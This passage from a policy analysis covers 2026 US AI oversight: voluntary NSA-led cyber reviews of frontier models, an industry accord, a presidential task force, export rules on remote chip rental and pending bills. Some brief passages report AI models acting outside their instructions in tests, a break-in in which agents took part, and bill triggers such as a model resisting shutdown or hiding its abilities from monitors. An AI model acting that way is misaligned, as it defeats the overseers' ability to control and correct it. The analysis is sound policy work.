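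The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day wait is large compared with the American lead over Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI and AISI estimate at four to eight months. A 90-day wait would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day wait between an eighth and a quarter. But 30 days is short for thorough testing. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2, CAISI took between two and six weeks to test it and write up the results.

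### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments until 1 August to set up the review: the Treasury; Defense (now called the Department of War), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, and NIST, which is CAISI's parent body. Of the four departments that vote on disputed export licences, only Defense was among the leaders. The order does not name State, Energy or BIS in this role, although the three lead departments could involve other agencies.

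Their first task was to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department.

It is not entirely clear whether the Director designates individual models or only sets the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes the order to mean that he designates individual models. If he only sets the threshold, two models with the same score should get the same result, whereas designating models one by one would give him more room to treat them differently.

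On either reading, coverage depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. The order also doesn't require anyone to test a model's safeguards, although the unpublished framework may go further.

### Thirty days, then the trusted partners

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few outside companies on 1 October. During development, the developer can ask the government whether the model is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned date, starting as early as 1 September. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, because a leak from a government computer could do as much damage as one from the developer.

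The developer and the government also jointly choose the outside companies, which the order calls trusted partners. These organisations get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic already had such a group for Mythos, including banks and large technology companies. On the day Trump signed the order, it announced that it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The order separately asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

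The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period between the two releases, so a developer could give its partners only one day of early access. The order also has no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aim of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The choice matters commercially because a bank that repairs its software in October has an advantage over a competitor that first sees the model in December.

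The order omits most of the duties a regulator might impose on developers, including protecting model weights, fixing weaknesses that officials find, and monitoring customers after release. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the due date for setting it up.

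### Why the ban on licensing did not protect Anthropic

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

The clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves their existing legal powers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on ECRA and the EAR, so the clause did not prohibit it, whether or not the letter was lawful on other grounds.

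Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, the developer could complain to the White House but could not sue under the order.

### What is known about the August framework

The order is public, but the framework is known only through press reports, many based on anonymous sources. A White House official said the administration had finished the framework on schedule by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials presented it on 4 August to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

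At the meeting, officials said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Before the meeting, Semafor had expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would mean tests much like CAISI's, with the NSA Director deciding which models are covered.

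The reports leave out most of what a developer would want to know, including the threshold, the tests and the agency that runs them. They also do not explain what officials would do if they found a serious danger or whether a developer could contest the finding.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials were also considering whether to extend the framework to open models. The argument for early review is stronger for these models because nobody can recall published weights. But a developer that normally publishes its weights on the first day would have to add a stage for trusted partners. A voluntary American review would also do little about the strongest Chinese models, since Z.ai and Moonshot AI are unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models.

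### Secret tests and secret criteria

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, as CAISI does with PortBench. One is that some tasks may contain working attacks on real software. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

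Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If the government published it, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, much as a manufacturer could limit a quantum computer to 99 qubits. Foreign governments might also learn which abilities worry the United States most. But without a published threshold, developers can't plan as they could under the weights entry of January 2025. Cooley contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

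The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask whether its model is covered. That works well for a company with a Washington office and staff who have security clearances. A forty-person start-up that adapts a model for security work may not realise it should ask. If officials tell the start-up that its model is covered, it cannot check whether they applied the same threshold to a larger competitor.

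The government could describe the threshold without revealing the test tasks. For example, a model might be covered if it can complete a long attack on a simulated company network without human help in a certain share of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute has published results of this kind for a test called The Last Ones. Developers could use that description of the threshold to build a similar test and estimate roughly where their models stand. Some would still aim just below the threshold, so officials would need the power to cover borderline models.

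There is much less reason to hide the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, who can see the weights or how a developer can object. Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and expected changes to the framework. The second reason is weak because BIS also changes its regulations often and publishes each version.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that were not at the August briefing would not take part because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

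### Can a developer refuse?

The administration says developers can choose whether to take part, and the text of the order supports this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order in early June, though Anthropic did so before Commerce restricted its models.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had reported in June that the controls on Anthropic effectively created a licensing regime that could extend to other developers.

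The threat of export controls partly supports this criticism. A company deciding in August whether to submit a model knew of Anthropic's shutdown in June and of Kessler's warning to developers who stayed outside the review. A 30-day delay is minor compared with that risk, especially for a company with many foreign customers. But Commerce restricted Anthropic before the framework existed, and BIS is not publicly known to have punished a developer for refusing a review. Companies do face pressure to submit, but it is unknown how often that pressure has changed a decision.

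Calling the framework a licence also overlooks the legal certainty that a real licence provides. A licensed exporter has permission to ship, but the order gives no such assurance to a developer that completes the review, and Commerce could still send it a letter the next day. The developer may therefore accept the delay of a licensing system without getting that certainty.

Others thought the order was too weak. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the order an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). A reckless developer can refuse the review, or take part and ignore the results.

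Both criticisms can be right, because the government has wide discretion to act but no duty to. Commerce could shut down a company over a minor weakness, and officials could overlook a serious one in a company they favored. A published standard for intervention would reduce both risks, even if the review remained voluntary.

Critics also disagree with the choice of agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final determination lies with the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, says in Nolan's article that she wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, so it is a good choice to design the tests. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes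 want to use a flaw that a model has found instead of having it repaired. These are good reasons to let the NSA test models while another agency decides what follows.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing and has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

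The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
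- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee this work and receive the reports.

These promises cover more dangers than the June order does, including biological and chemical threats and models that act outside their instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done the latter in tests that summer. The promises also still apply after a model is released.

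The outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company sets its filter to block 90 percent of requests for attack code. An auditor who finds that it blocks 91 percent can report that the control works, even if a patient attacker could still get through. To judge whether 90 percent is enough, the auditor would need an outside standard. The companies promised to meet and develop common standards, but these did not exist when they signed.

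The reports go to the company's board rather than the government, whereas under a CFIUS agreement a federal agency would check compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light regulatory approach.

The accord still has some value. Directors who receive a written warning about a dangerous model would find it harder to claim ignorance later. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which gives Congress a starting point the companies have endorsed. However, El Cronista reported that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

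### A task force with 120 days

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

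Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal report on the charter and the other members, who include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to assess the risks in three areas:

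- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- control of models and accountability for them.

The task force is to examine how companies report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks to the government, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Clayton said it would also consider what Congress could do. The Journal reported that, under the charter, risk is still to be managed mainly through industry.

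Export controls are an obvious candidate among the existing powers, since Commerce has already used them against a model. If the task force judged a release too dangerous, Lutnick could send another letter within hours. But only Commerce could send it, and it would raise the same legal questions as the first.

Clayton has compared the task with finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison is helpful, but financial regulators can inspect banks' books and penalise them, while the task force has no comparable powers over AI developers.

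### Auditors by New Year's Eve

In early October there was no sign that the task force would enforce the accord. On 3 December, however, its leaders met the six signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
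| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls in "critical areas" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Semafor thought the meeting gave the accord more weight, according to its report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Outsiders can now at least check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, if the company discloses it.

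The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for those auditors to apply. An auditor hired in December could help write the standards, but would then be assessing its own work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no deadline for finishing an audit, no clear penalty for missing a date and no definition of "critical areas". Faisal adds that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

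The first board reviews should take place about two weeks before the task force's report is due. The accord's published terms do not require the companies to share anything, but if they share the results, the task force could compare six sets of controls before deciding whether to recommend legislation.

### Senior officials without a decision to make

The task force brings together more senior people than any export licensing committee below the cabinet-level Review Board. But it advises on policy and does not decide cases:

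| Body | Who decides | Rule | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing committees | The Operating Committee's chair, then higher officials | The chair alone at first, then majority votes | Agencies can appeal up to the President |
| End-User Review Committee | The member agencies | Majority to list a party, unanimity to remove it | A dissenting agency can escalate |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The NSA Director, on coverage only | Alone, after consulting other officials | None in the order |
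| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody, on individual models | No known voting rule | No decision to appeal |

The hacking threshold does not measure nuclear risks. If the NSA Director found that a model fell below it, but Department of Energy scientists thought the model could help somebody build a nuclear device, the department would have no formal way to object under the June order. In an export licence dispute, it could escalate its objection within five days of a decision. Without that process, the Secretary of Energy could take the matter to the task force or directly to Trump, who could tell Lutnick to act. That might be faster than going through the licensing committees, but it would depend on access to the President and on Commerce's willingness to follow his instructions.

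The developer would be in a similar position. It could argue its case through the Frontier Model Forum or call the White House, as Zuckerberg and Musk did in May. A smaller company would probably have more use for a written decision and a deadline for an appeal.

The task force's charter allows the administration to extend its work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a government agency. A transfer could give the work permanent staff, but the agency would still need legal authority to require tests or withhold a model.

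## The November 2026 rule on remote use of AI chips

BIS extended one of the government's existing powers while the task force was still studying which of them could be used. Since 19 November 2026, the owner of a data centre outside the United States may need a US licence to rent out chips to a Chinese customer, even if it bought the chips years ago. Most end-use controls concern what the parties know when an item ships, but this rule also covers what the buyer starts doing later.

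Companies headquartered in China already faced BIS restrictions on buying the most advanced chips, wherever they operated. But they could apparently still rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China fell. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but data centres could also sell the computing power to Chinese customers, seemingly without breaking any rule.

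BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on the day it was published. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

### Which chips and which customers

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. It covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers in 4A090 that contain them, and related software and technology. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. Licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS says otherwise, and officials review applications case by case.

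A customer counts if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or Country Group D:5. This group consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts, while an Irish company with a Chinese chief executive does not.

The rule also applies when customers train or provide models for companies from these countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A French start-up that rents chips to build a model for a Chinese bank could therefore bring the data centre it uses under the rule.

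The rule has one exclusion, for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. The customer may use the data centre's computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop can rent chips to rank its products, but the exclusion no longer applies if it also uses them to write product descriptions.

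### The threshold of 758 chips

The licence requirement starts when a data centre gives these companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". BIS calculates total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip speed, as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on eight-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay below the limit and 758 exceed it.

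The same calculation for other chips, with TPP figures from National Law Review, gives:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is low, less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy without a licence. BIS says it wants to control amounts of computing power that can train or run advanced models. The limit looks cautious for training. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would take more than two years to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. The same chips are far more useful for running an existing model or training one further.

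A data centre operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if their only link is digital. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily use them to train one large model, because training would require the sites to work together, but it could run ten copies of a model it already had.

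The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Under section 744.24, the same Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia.

### What a seller has to find out

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which the EAR defines broadly. To discourage sellers from simply not asking questions, BIS added a note on what it expects of them.

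The seller should obtain information about the checks that the foreign data centre makes on its own customers, and be able to show it to BIS. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

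BIS had tried a smaller version of this in January 2026. One of its conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, was that the final recipient would screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule also requires a seller that ships without a licence to tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need permission from BIS, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. A data centre operator in Osaka that has never dealt with BIS will therefore at least have heard of the rule.

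### When the chips stay put and the customer changes

If the Osaka operator buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 and plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese games company, the seller needs no licence under section 744.24. The Chinese company's share would be about 7.9 million TPP. If the games company wants to rent 800 chips instead in June 2027, its share would rise to about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence before agreeing. This applies even though no chips have moved, and the original seller may not know about the change.

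BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR have long controlled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the duty falls on whoever has the chips at the time, even if that company took no part in the original sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Building the chips into foreign-made servers does not exempt them either, because BIS does not apply its usual allowance for small amounts of US content when somebody in the supply chain knows of a restricted use.

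Operators that had such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Given BIS's recent delays, an operator that applied in December could still miss the deadline.

### Five countries and the designers of chips

The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Officials consider how well a country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS. A recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, product, quantity and total performance.

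Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which is not in BIS's summary. It probably does so because BIS restored older requirements for several country groups, one of which includes the Emirates.

The rule makes it harder for factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and it has removed some of the ways a factory could prove otherwise when the designer comes from a country of concern or one of the five. The designer generally needs to be on a list of approved companies or qualify as "authorised". Designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval faced immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

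### Commerce's rule, written by the Treasury

In its 15 November announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies often consult each other on rules, but they seldom announce that others wrote a rule they are issuing. WilmerHale read the statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

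BIS did not explain the wording. It could be a simple acknowledgement, or Commerce may have wanted exporters to know whom to blame. The second explanation better fits earlier reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China.

Outside events may have made it hard to delay the rule further. According to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA relayed, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

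The formal appeals process between agencies covers licences, not new rules, so it could not have settled this disagreement. The White House could settle it, and this time it got Commerce to publish the rule. But Commerce still interprets the rule, handles the applications and enforces the conditions. The Treasury helped to write the rule that now requires companies to apply for licences, but it has no vote in the committees that decide disputed ones. Case-by-case review lets a reluctant Commerce Department grant most of the licences, or a nervous one delay them.

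In March 2026, BIS withdrew its draft replacement for parts of the AI Diffusion Rule from White House review. Other agencies can object during that review, so a disagreement is a plausible reason, but Commerce may also have changed its mind or given in to large buyers, which the draft would have required to invest in the United States. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of a split between agencies than the November announcement. Companies spent most of 2026 without knowing what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and the replacement came from departments other than Commerce, which they had expected to issue it.

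### Is renting out a chip an export?

The rule is in tension with BIS's older advice on cloud computing. In that advice, BIS treated the sale of computing capacity as outside the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale notes that companies widely relied on this advice.

BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill that would extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The bill has not become law and will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless enacted by then. BIS issued a rule on the same subject anyway, calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

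The strength of the legal argument depends on which part of the rule a company challenges. BIS has a strong legal case when an American firm ships chips knowing that a Chinese company will use them remotely, because the chips are physical items that leave the United States and BIS has always been able to ask what such items are for.

A later change of customer is harder to classify. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can occur without the chips moving. The Osaka operator could argue that it was still the user, and still used the chips to rent out computing power, when the games company asked for 300 more. BIS would reply that the test is whom the computing power serves.

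The 90-day deadline for existing customers is the weakest part of the rule. If an operator bought its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, it is hard to identify a transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Operators may apply anyway because they will want to buy more chips and may fear future restrictions.

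BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement for chips going to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this requirement already covered a data centre where such a company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. Companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. A data centre whose 600 H100s all served one Chinese customer would be below the new threshold but, on this reading, could have been in breach since November 2023.

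Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. The criticism is fair, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and BIS's general advice that computing services were outside the EAR was still available. A company that read both carefully could have concluded in good faith that its contract was legal.

Courts may hear few of these arguments. A company that sues has to show a clear departure from the statute, and a foreign operator that depends on American chips has good reason not to antagonize the agency that licenses those chips.

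### The cases for and against the rule

The security argument for the rule is that a Chinese military contractor training a model gains about as much from renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia as from owning them in Shenzhen, so controlling ownership alone achieves little. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

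Renting differs from owning in ways that weaken this argument. An operator can end a rental contract overnight, but nobody can switch off a chip in Shenzhen. Rented chips also leave records that a government could ask to see. If Chinese companies respond by buying Chinese chips, the United States loses the income and access to those records. The rule makes the most sense if these companies can't buy enough good Chinese chips, but whether they can is uncertain.

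The companies' complaints are mostly practical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to learn about their customers' customers, but their existing contracts may give them no right to ask. For example, a cloud provider in Finland whose reseller sells capacity to software firms across Asia may find it very hard to determine how many of its chips serve companies with a Chinese parent. If it cannot, its supplier may refuse to ship chips to it.

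Friendly governments have a different grievance, which is that their companies face stricter rules than American ones. A Malaysian data centre company, for example, now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor next door can receive with a monthly report. For preventing diversion, a company's ownership is a reasonable clue but a poor substitute for inspection. The American company is also subject to the limit on Chinese customers. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and worse treatment under US export controls. Malaysia seems to have decided to cooperate. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

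Still, the rule is less strict for most countries than the one it replaced. A German or Indian data centre without large Chinese customers can buy any number of chips if it can document who its customers are.

### Could a rule for models work the same way?

A regulator of AI models would face the problem that section 744.24 is meant to solve for chips, because a model that was acceptable at release can become dangerous when its developer connects it to new tools, relaxes a filter or offers it to a new group of customers. The November rule makes the chip operator ask again when the use changes, instead of trying to predict every use at the time of sale.

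The presumption that missing information counts against a chip seller also seems worth copying, because it gives the seller no reason to remain ignorant, whereas the ENFORCE Act rewards careless testing. A rule for models could similarly presume that a model has a dangerous ability if its developer cannot produce adequate test results. The burden would have to be realistic, though, since a small developer may be no more able to test for nuclear risks than the Finnish cloud provider is to identify every user.

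However, the monitoring under section 744.24 covers who an operator's customers are and how much computing power they get, but very little of what they do with it. An animation studio with a Chinese parent needs a licence for 758 chips, while a hacking group that rents 5,000 through a Dutch front company may go unnoticed. Only the recommender exclusion depends on what the chips are used to compute, and proving that a customer never uses them for anything else might require the operator to inspect private work. A developer that runs its own model is better placed to catch misuse because it can read the requests and stop an attack in progress, but it then has to look at what millions of ordinary users write.

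The rule also does not create regular inspections, so BIS will depend on operators' records, sellers' questions and a limited number of visits abroad. After only a few weeks, there is no evidence of how honestly operators count.

Chips are also easier to track than models. They have serial numbers, use a lot of power and can serve only a limited number of customers at once. If BIS refuses the Osaka operator a licence in June, the operator can cut the games company back to 500 chips the same day, but it cannot take back a model that the company has already trained on the chips and copied to a server in China.

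## How a committee with binding powers could be designed

Congress could give a review committee the powers that the voluntary framework and the White House task force lack. By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced or were negotiating several bills that would let officials delay, restrict or shut down an AI model. The three leading House bills would give that decision to a single official or agency, whereas four departments vote on disputed export licences.

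### Four proposals before Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would create something close to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, plus a single 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

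The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A developer would not need permission for an ordinary release.

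The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security act through CISA after an incident. An incident could be a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage would also count.

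Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a fourth proposal in September, but no text was public yet. Stan (2026) writes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026).

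| Proposal | Reviewer | Trigger | Deadline | Power | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Planned release or substantial modification | 30 days plus 30; release allowed if missed | Make release depend on its recommendations | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, then the Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier reports in 72 hours; orders last 45 or 90 days | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Hearing, then federal court |
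| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Incident outside testing | None for the order; five days to answer a petition | Order measures up to a shutdown | Petition, then federal court |
| Senate draft | Commerce, with government auditors | Release of an unsafe advanced model | Not public | Block a release | Federal court |

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the trigger for binding powers matters. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the Secretary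 could have issued an order only after finding that the same agents could soon do far more damage than they did in July.

Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill text would create a more collective body, an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, as part of a plan to test models before public release. The plan would cover models that perform well, or could with modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

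### After the midterm elections

By early December, there was no public sign that any of the three House bills had passed a committee, and all three will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wanted his bill passed before that deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan has since begun rewriting the act and may continue without Obernolte. Her new outline would let states keep stricter laws, but the original bill would override state rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks.

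Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, so he might veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act had eleven co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

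### What a new statute would have to settle

A committee would need a new statute, because neither ECRA nor the part of the Defense Production Act that BIS relied on in 2024 is a good basis for stopping a release to American customers. An executive order can require agencies to cooperate, but it cannot authorize them to fine a developer that ignores them.

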